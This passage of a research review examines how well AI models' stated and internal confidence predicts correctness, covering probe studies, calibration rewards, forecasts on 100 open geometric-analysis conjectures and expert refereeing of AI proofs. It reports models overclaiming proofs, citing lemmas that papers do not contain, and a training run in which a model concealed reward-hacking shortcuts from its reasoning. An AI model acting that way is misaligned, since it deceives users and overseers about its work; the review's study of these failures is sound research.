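These improvements are large, but they are mostly evidence that the probe is well calibrated. The model states roughly the number that the researchers computed for it, which they could have shown to the user directly.

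### A judgement stored after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of stated confidence. They investigated whether a model works out its confidence when asked, or has already done so by the time it finishes its answer. In their main experiments, they gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, a trivia question with its own earlier answer, then asked how confident it was.

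Changing the activations at the line break just after the answer shifted the stated confidence, most effectively at layers 21 to 25. At the point where the model was about to state its confidence, the same kind of change worked best at layers 30 to 35. Changes one token after the line break had no effect on the stated confidence. This suggests that an assessment forms at the line break and moves to the later position when needed.

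The model's stated confidence fell when researchers replaced the activations at the line break in a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence question, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect. The activations at the line break also predicted stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities did, so stated confidence doesn't just reflect those probabilities.

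Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and an expected calibration error of 0.12, so the assessment was somewhat useful. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Miao and Ungar studied forecasts by smaller models, while Kumaran and colleagues studied judgements made after answering, when there was an answer to assess. An assessment can also strongly influence stated confidence without reflecting information about correctness found elsewhere in the activations.

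### Probing during the reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer several times before they stop. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces wherever the model wrote a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". They had another model extract the answer from each part and mark it as right or wrong, then trained a small probe to predict those marks. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

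The probes did best on mathematics. For the largest Qwen model, their AUROC was above 0.9 on competition problems. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.84 on ordinary mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic problems. Probes trained on the ordinary chat version of that Llama model did much worse, which suggests that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the signal or makes it easier to find.

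A probe trained on one kind of problem didn't always work on another. The Llama probe trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.63 on logic. The probe trained on logic ranked answers to competition mathematics as well as a probe trained on that task (0.81 against 0.80), but its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the other probe. A probe can therefore still rank answers well on new problems while its probabilities become far less accurate, and nobody can detect this without known answers to check against.

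Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model as soon as it had an answer that scored high enough. This cut the number of tokens by 24% without lowering accuracy. The models had kept reasoning after their activations indicated that an answer was probably right, like the model that kept checking its answer of 49 after double-checking it.

### Difficulty, topic or correctness

All of these probes might be predicting something other than whether an answer is right. Like stated confidence, a probe can get a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A probe that detects only which half a question belongs to gives the same score to every answer within each half. Of the successes, 90% come from the easy half, and of the failures, 90% come from the hard half. The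 AUROC is

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe may well be detecting a problem's difficulty, because it uses activations from before the model answers and predicts an average over 50 attempts. Difficulty is useful for forecasting success, but it can't show whether a particular proof is sound. Zhang and colleagues found that their probe's accuracy was only 14 points below its peak a tenth of the way into a stretch of reasoning, well before the answer appeared, which also fits a signal about the problem. The saving in tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, since stopping early on easy problems would save tokens too.

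A question's topic can mislead a probe in the same way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test that mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets the easy questions right and the later ones wrong, so a probe that detects "this question mentions 2025" appears to detect correctness. If the test also includes obscure questions about the past, which the model gets wrong, date alone no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

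The paper also recommends a baseline that predicts success from the question's year, subject, length and keywords, without using the activations. Only the amount by which a probe beats this baseline counts as evidence of information inside the model. Most probing studies omit this comparison. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the related point that a flexible enough probe can recover anything that could be worked out from the input. It also describes a second check, which is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it does.

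*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses a stricter design. The researchers had the model answer each question 20 times and included the share of correct answers in their analysis, so a signal had to provide information beyond how well the model knew the subject. They also compared their probes with a baseline built from the words and lengths of the questions and answers.

### When the model's own judgement is wrong

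*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) removes the effect of difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times, and Lu kept one right and one wrong answer where both existed. The model separately judged whether each answer was correct. These judgements were usually right, so a probe trained on correctness could instead be detecting what the model would say about its answer.

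To distinguish a signal for correctness from one for the model's own judgement, Lu looked at cases where the two conflict. Suppose a model wrongly answers 197 to 14 × 14 and then accepts that answer. A signal for correctness should score it lower than a right answer that the model rejects, while a signal for the model's judgement should score it higher.

Lu built a probe from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, without using the model's judgements. Lu used the probe to score answers about film actors, then repeated the test with the subjects swapped. In all eight combinations of model and subject, wrong answers that the model accepted tended to score higher than right answers it rejected, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87 for that ordering.

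Lu then split the signal into a part associated with judgement and a part associated with correctness. The judgement part still predicted judgements in the other subject, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness part predicted correctness worse than guessing, with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44.

The last result doesn't mean that the probes are useless, because it could follow from how the cases were chosen. Suppose the activations contain a single imperfect clue to correctness, and the model accepts an answer whenever the clue is favourable. A probe for that clue would predict correctness fairly well over all answers. But it would be wrong whenever the model's judgement was wrong, because both rely on the same clue. Lu chose only cases where the model's judgement was wrong and the model was sure of it, and notes that they don't show how common the conflict is in ordinary use.

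For a claim to have solved a hard problem, however, these are the cases that matter. If a model has written a flawed proof and judges it correct, a probe may well agree. It could catch a model that states 95% while its activations suggest 40%, but it gives much less protection against a model whose internal assessment is also mistaken. (Lu tested only simple linear signals, so a probe built for one particular task might do better.)

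### Why it pays to claim success

Even when a model's activations contain a useful estimate of whether its answer is right, the model has to learn to state that estimate, and ordinary training does little to reward this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or an admission of failure scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p points on average, which is better than admitting failure whenever p is above zero, even at one in a thousand.

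If a wrong answer instead costs c points, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its average score from answering is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with c = 3, when it has more than a 75% chance. With c = 3, a model that answers with only a 10% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average.

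Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model under the first scheme to a student who guesses on a hard exam because a blank earns nothing. They argue that some false statements are a statistical consequence of learning from text, since a model that can't tell a false statement from a true one will sometimes produce the false one. But they think the problem persists because most of the tests that developers compete on give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores higher. They want those tests scored differently, and they don't think adding more tests for false statements would be enough.

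DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero had the same feature, since it gave accuracy points only for a matching final answer. On a problem that the model never solves, as with most open conjectures, every attempt gets the same accuracy score, whether it ends in a false claim or an honest admission of failure. The model can't learn from this reward how to behave on such problems, so it is likely to carry over habits from problems it can solve, where claiming an answer earns points.

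### A penalty that favours the true probability

Charging for wrong answers teaches a model when to answer, but not what probability to state. For that, developers can use the Brier score as a penalty. If the true chance of success is p and the model states q, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on what the model states. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart, so the penalty is smallest when the model states the true probability. If the true chance is 10%, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, while stating 10% gives 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

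Used alone, this penalty has a loophole, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding back the point for a right answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A model that states its true chance then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. That rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real probability.

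Not every penalty of this type works. The logarithmic penalty, the usual alternative, is also smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. But when that probability is 50%, the penalty is 0.69, more than the 0.5 points the model gets for the answer on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would incur no penalty, so the model would score higher by giving one.

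### What happened when researchers trained on it

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model should have been less sure of its answers to those questions. They trained one copy only on whether its answer was right and another on the combined reward, then tested both on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets.

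| | Accuracy, same kind | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The copy trained only for right answers must have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. It got 37% of the questions wrong, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it had always stated 100%. Its calibration error fell during training only because it got more questions right. On the other question sets, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration error rose.

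The combined reward lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point and brought calibration error down to 0.03. Most of that gain came from matching the model's average confidence to its average accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.21, and it would have scored 0.24 by stating 62% every time. An AUROC of 0.69 means its confidence was still a rough guide to which answers were right. A penalty can't make a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones if it has no information that separates them.

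Damani and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the copy trained only for right answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.55, and 0.53 on the other question sets, so on these questions a model trained to state its confidence did better than a probe on a model that wasn't. This doesn't fit the idea that the activations always contain a good estimate that only needs to be read out. They suggest that the model trained to state its confidence may benefit from writing about its uncertainty and from having to adjust its confidence as its accuracy improves during training.

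On mathematics, calibration error was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the combined one. Xiong and colleagues had found that earlier models gave high confidence to contradictory answers, and the model trained with the combined reward did this less often. A version first trained on 500 examples of DeepSeek-R1 discussing its uncertainty was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of rewards and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

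All of this training needs questions whose answers the developers already know. A calibration error of 0.21 on other question sets is much better than 0.46, but still seven times the error on the kind of question the model trained on. Open conjectures differ from training questions far more than one question set differs from another, and the reward can't correct the model's confidence on a conjecture until somebody settles it.

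### A taste for confident answers

Chat models usually also go through preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If people can't tell which answer is right, they may choose the one that sounds surer. Training can therefore teach the model to sound sure whether or not it is right, and can also make its wrong answers more persuasive.

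Miao and Ungar cite a 2025 study by Jixuan Leng and colleagues as evidence that preference training makes models overconfident, as do Damani and colleagues. Tian and colleagues found that after such training, stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probabilities. The two findings are compatible because stated confidence and token probabilities can both be too high.

Miao and Ungar's measurements only partly support the claim. Average stated confidence was about 88% for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama, compared with 66% and 45% for the untuned versions on mathematics problems. Mistral's barely changed, from 65% before tuning to 63% after. The averages are also unstable, since untuned Llama's confidence on one set of exam questions is 49% in one of the paper's tables and 19% in another. Even if the averages were reliable, the comparison couldn't isolate the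 effect of preference training, because tuning includes other kinds of training too.

Training can also change a model's reliability without changing its tone. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training a model on another model's output changes its internal confidence, but doesn't necessarily change how decisively it writes. A reader who has learned how much to trust one model's phrasing can't assume the same phrasing from a related model is equally trustworthy.

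### Penalising what the model admits

Developers might try to penalise unwanted statements in the reasoning trace directly. Google did this by accident in a training run, with a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

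The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. During training, the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

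If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking terms would then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut, rather than from more shortcuts going unmentioned.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. That makes the penalty the likely cause, although the comparison covers only two runs. A developer who penalised false statements such as "that settles it" in a trace could get a similar result, with fewer such statements and just as many wrong answers. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it compares the stated probability with whether the answer was right,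 so a model can't reduce it just by choosing different words.

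## Forecasting success on open conjectures

Scoring a forecast on an open conjecture requires waiting to see whether the model settles it. Khaitan and colleagues recorded a model's forecasts for 100 conjectures, let it work on them for almost three weeks, and then counted the ones it had solved.

### A list the model drew up itself

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, was asked to list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes such as soap films. The model had to estimate at least a 50% chance of settling each one, by a proof or a counterexample, in one or two focused sessions. Half had to be conjectures that people in the field would recognise, though not famous ones, so that the list wouldn't contain only obscure, easy problems. On 12 August 2026, the model put its chance of settling each conjecture between 50% and 99%.

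Until 1 September, instances of the same model worked on all 100 problems. They could search the web and research papers, run calculations, save files and work in parallel. For each problem, they reconstructed the exact statement from its source, looked for counterexamples, tried to find a proof, and wrote down the smallest remaining obstacle. A solution counted only after a separate instance had checked its hypotheses, calculations and scope. The researchers also had the accepted proofs checked in Lean, though some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts not yet in Lean's mathematical library.

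### From 100 problems to 87

Eight of the conjectures were already solved when the model gave its forecasts. It had solved two of them itself while compiling the list. One of these was the conjecture that a certain weighted surface area stays below 2 for every convex body in every dimension, and a nine-dimensional cube of the right size is a counterexample. Other people had published solutions to the remaining six, but the model wrongly listed five of those as open and gave them forecasts of 50% to 65%.

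The researchers dropped five more problems because of their wording. Three didn't pose a clear true-or-false question, and the model had answered the other two only by exploiting a missing condition. Of the 87 left, the model solved 9. People solved another 3 during the study, and these count as failures for the model. The remaining 75 stayed open.

(The paper's abstract suggests that the exclusions came before the attempts, but its methods section describes attempts on all 100, so the researchers made at least some exclusions after seeing the results. It made little difference. With no exclusions, the model solved 13 of 100, with a mean forecast of 62% and an AUROC of 0.709.)

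### Far too high, but in roughly the right order

On the 87 problems the mean forecast was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103. Added together, the forecasts amount to about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
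| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The forecasts were too high in every confidence band, so the ECE of 0.513 equals the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored. Always forecasting the actual success rate of 10.3% would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew that rate in advance.

The model was much better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them than at estimating those likelihoods, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%), a success rate 3.3 times as high in the first group. The ratio would be higher with a cut-off of 0.70 (4.7) or 0.80 (4.3), so it doesn't depend on a lucky choice of threshold.

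### Mistaking a reduction for a proof

The model's highest forecast of success on an unsolved problem was 90%, for a conjecture about the index of a doughnut-like minimal hypersurface. A minimal surface, such as a soap film, is one whose area doesn't change to first order under small deformations. Its index counts the independent ways of deforming it that reduce its area. The model reduced the question to a set of inequalities that had to hold uniformly, but couldn't prove them.

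The model also left another index conjecture, rated at 85%, unresolved. It showed that the index is four if two explicit numbers have the right signs, and Lean confirmed this step, but the model never established the signs.

According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model's recurring failure was mistaking a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction replaces one statement with another that may be just as hard to prove, but the mistake is easy to make because a reduction looks like most of the work.

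Numerical evidence also misled the model. Suppose a proof needs a quantity to be positive for every value of a parameter, and the computed values are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as the parameter approaches an extreme. All three are positive, but they are shrinking, so the computation can't rule out a change of sign closer to the extreme. Several sign conditions in the study had margins that shrank toward zero like this.

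The literature was the last source of false promise. A conjecture can look nearly solved because its statement is ambiguous and has an easy reading that its author didn't intend, or because the list of open problems it came from is out of date.

### What the model claimed afterwards

After attempting the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, the model put forward 11 answers. Nine were solutions, and the other two answered faulty wordings of the problems. For the 75 problems still open at the end, it reported partial progress and claimed no solution. About four in five of its reviewed claims were right, compared with about one in ten of its forecasts.

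The reviewing instances probably deserve much of the credit. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many claimed proofs these instances rejected, or how confident the instances that wrote the proofs had been. Without a reviewer, an instance may still tell a mathematician about the "wonderful insight". The study also didn't collect a second probability after each attempt, so it has no post-attempt calibration error to compare with the 0.513.

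Review doesn't always help this much. Kaddour and colleagues had three models forecast success on 100 hard software tasks, then had fresh copies of those models review the finished patches.

| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast | Mean after review | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
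| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Although the reviewers could see the patch, they were slightly worse than the forecasters at telling good patches from bad. The difference is within the margin of error for each of the three models, but it goes in the same direction for all of them. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts reviewers from how hard the task is. In one failed attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact setting name it couldn't look up, while the reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave 82%.

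A coding agent nearly always produces a patch, so the reviewer has something plausible to look at. An attempt to settle a conjecture often ends with a visible gap, which is easier to report honestly. The proof reviewers also had specific things to check, so they were more like the reviewers whom Kaddour and colleagues told to look for bugs. Those reviewers were 13 to 15 points less overconfident than the ordinary ones.

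### How the choice of problems affects the gap

A model that picks its own problems will tend to pick those it has overestimated its chance of solving. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving each conjecture in a field, but forecasts 10% for a random half of them and 50% for the rest. Its average forecast is correct. If it then picks only the conjectures it rated at 50%, it will solve about 30% of them and appear overconfident by 20 percentage points.

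Selection doesn't fully explain the model's overconfidence. A calibrated model would solve half of the problems it rated at 50%, no matter how it chose them, so selection can exaggerate a model's average overconfidence but can't make a calibrated model overconfident.

The request also pushed the forecasts up. Because no forecast could be below 50%, any model that solved 9 of 87 problems would have shown a gap of about 40 points or more. The model also had to find 100 conjectures that met this minimum. Of the 92 open problems, 21 got exactly 50%, and 16 of those were among the better-known problems, where the model may have been making up the numbers.

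The 51-point gap is therefore a good reason for mathematicians to be cautious when they ask a model which open problems it can solve. It is less informative about conjectures they bring to the model themselves. Testing those would require forecasts on problems the model didn't choose, preferably ones picked at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples its conjectures at random, and its prompt for a second attempt tells the model to treat the first as "untrusted research notes" and not to adopt that attempt's verdict.

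Success rates on problems chosen by people vary widely. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. With a budget of $50 per attempt, the models resolved 147, or 30%, though most of these conjectures had probably received little attention before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts a newer OpenAI model's rate at 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement by the company. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Anyone using a base rate instead of a model's forecast has to decide which of these sets their problem resembles.

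### How far to trust the ranking

With only nine successes, the AUROC of 0.714 is uncertain. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives its standard error from the AUROC itself (A), the number of successes (n₁) and the number of failures (n₀):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 9 successes and 78 failures, SE is 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.91. The comparison of the top 17 problems with the rest is no firmer. If the forecasts had been random, the top 17 would still have included four or more of the nine successes about 7% of the time.

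Both calculations treat the problems as independent, but the nine solutions came from only six arguments. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by sorting the 92 open problems into 66 groups of related ones and resampling whole groups. The resulting interval, 0.41 to 0.91, includes 0.5, so the model's ranking could have been no better than chance.

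Effort could also have distorted the ranking. The paper doesn't report how long the instances spent on each problem. If they worked harder on problems with high forecasts, they would have solved more of those for that reason alone. The forecasts were supposed to cover one or two sessions, while the original list assumed several weeks of work. Prompts may matter too. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same release, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, open for about 50 years, after OpenAI told it not to give up.

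The model's forecasts seem to have adjusted too little for how well known a problem was. On the 46 lesser-known open problems, its mean forecast was 65% and it solved eight (17%). On the 46 better-known ones, its mean forecast was 58% and it solved one (2%), which had a forecast of 50%, the lowest possible. More people have probably tried and failed to solve the better-known conjectures, but the mean forecast was only 7 percentage points lower for that group, while the success rate was 15 points lower.

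This evidence comes from one field and one model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few days after the attempts ended (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026), and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study using that model or a rival company's.

### Deciding where to spend effort

If the ranking is real, it is useful. Among the 17 problems rated at 0.75 or more, the model needed about four attempts per solution, against 14 for the rest. Someone who could make only 17 attempts would do better to start with those 17, even if the probabilities are wrong. They would miss five of the nine solutions, including the only one to a better-known conjecture. The researchers concede in an appendix that, without records of effort, the comparison doesn't establish that using the ranking reduces the computing needed.

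Deciding whether to attempt a problem at all is different, because it depends on the size of the forecast. A mathematician who attempted every problem with a forecast of at least 50% would have attempted all 87.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this kind of decision by offering models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every contract, even after seeing itself fail, and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half and began to make money, although it got no better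 at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. All the models made roughly rational choices given their forecasts, so their bad decisions came from forecasts that were too high.

Newer models still overestimate their chances of success on practical tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks, such as configuring a server. Forecasts from GLM-5.2, a large open model, were 13 percentage points too high on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Those from Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a consumer device, were 38 and 41 points too high. On one task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

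*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses small agents that do simulated household chores to distinguish knowing which tasks are easier from predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed. Early in an attempt, the agents' confidence predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.83 across different tasks. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 in one set of results and 0.46 in another. Knowing which conjectures are easier is enough to choose which one to attack, but it doesn't help with deciding when to abandon an attempt.

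Kaddour and colleagues studied that second decision by asking for new estimates during the work. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much on the tasks it went on to solve as on those it didn't. Stopping the runs with low estimates would have ended runs that were going to succeed along with those that were going to fail.

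Knowing that a problem is hard also doesn't settle what to do about it. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) had a model estimate its chance of solving a problem in one attempt, without working on it. These estimates could predict the risk of failure, but not which form of collaboration between models would be worth the cost.

Training a model on its own results can improve its forecasts. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that ten models' forecasts were essentially unrelated to their accuracy before such training and much better afterward, when tested on topics not used in training. Nine solved conjectures would be far too few to train a model this way.

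### People forecasting their own projects

Khaitan and colleagues remark that mathematicians also misjudge what they can solve and may sink years into a problem. They didn't ask any mathematicians to forecast these 100 conjectures, so there is no direct comparison. The nearest one comes from medicine. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the scientists in charge of new trials to estimate the chance of a positive main result, of recruiting enough patients, and of finishing on time.

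| Forecast | Number | Mean forecast | Happened | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: settle the conjecture | 87 | 62% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Scientists: positive result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Scientists: enough patients | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Scientists: finish on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The scientists had also chosen their own projects, and presumably wouldn't have started trials they expected to fail. On the main result, their forecasts were much closer to the truth than the model's, but they scored no better than they would have by always saying 50%. On timing, they were even more overconfident than the model was about conjectures, and could barely tell which trials would finish on time. Only 17% of those invited took part, and each gave forecasts for a single trial, so the figures describe the group rather than any one person's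 judgement.

People tend to underestimate how long tasks will take, a bias known as the planning fallacy, but models don't seem to. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three recent models how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its time on 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively. An agent can finish well before its forecast time and still have failed at the task.

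## Claims of proof and discovery put before experts

Anyone who knows the field well enough can judge a finished proof straight away, whereas a forecast about an open conjecture may take years to settle. Checking proofs takes experts' time, so most of the evidence comes from small tests. The most careful are from First Proof, a project that collects results mathematicians have proved but not yet published, so that models can't look up the proofs.

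### Ten confident proofs in February

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, which are minor theorems on the way to a larger result, and gave everyone about a week to prove them. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten in the mathematicians' own trials. Only the proofs of the ninth and tenth were right, and a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A proof sketch for the first was also online, in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps.

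OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and posted all ten attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered that count to five. The company's researchers had thought the proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed their minds after reading First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

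According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the other five appeared to be correct by March, and Google's research agent Aletheia seemed to have six right, though experts disagreed about one of those. Together the two companies had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, at least in part.

OpenAI's model produced ten proofs, its researchers backed six of them, and five held up. Neither five in ten nor five in six measures how reliable the model's own claims are, because the researchers sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to clarify steps after experts commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts.

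Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved, said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some of the errors were hard to find. A model would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

### Thirty-nine solutions and thirty referees

For the second round, First Proof ran the models itself and recruited 30 referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the problems' authors tried them on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of them. The problems were therefore harder for AI than a random sample of research lemmas would have been.

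Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call models many times to break up a problem and check the work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both used mainly ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil lost one problem to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

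At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A mathematical gap called for minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible solution had to get at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

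| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On problem 5, about an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes. Momus's result probably understates what it can do, because its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted the run.

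### Detail in the wrong places

The referees repeatedly found that the systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest ones. Where the proof most needed an argument, a system might only appeal to "standard arguments" or cite a paper that didn't contain the result.

Problem 3 is simple enough to follow. Take any weights w₁, …, wₘ that are not negative and add up to 1. Each weight counts with probability p, independently of the others. For which p is it always true that

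Pr[the weights that count add up to at least p] ≥ p ?

Two weights of 1/2 rule out every p strictly between 1/2 and 1, because both must count for the total to reach p, and the chance of that is p², which is less than p. Three weights of 1/3 rule out every p strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. At least two must count, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, also less than p. At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.352. The inequality does hold at exactly 1/2 and at 1.

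That leaves values of p up to 1/3, which are the hard cases. The mathematicians who set the problem, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove the inequality only for p below 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it up to 1/3 may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both handled the easy values correctly. For the hard ones, they relied on two lemmas that they attributed to published papers, but the papers don't seem to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. One of ChatGPT's lemmas, in a slightly weaker form, would imply another open conjecture. Both solutions were rejected. ProofCouncil passed with a more modest result, proving the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6.

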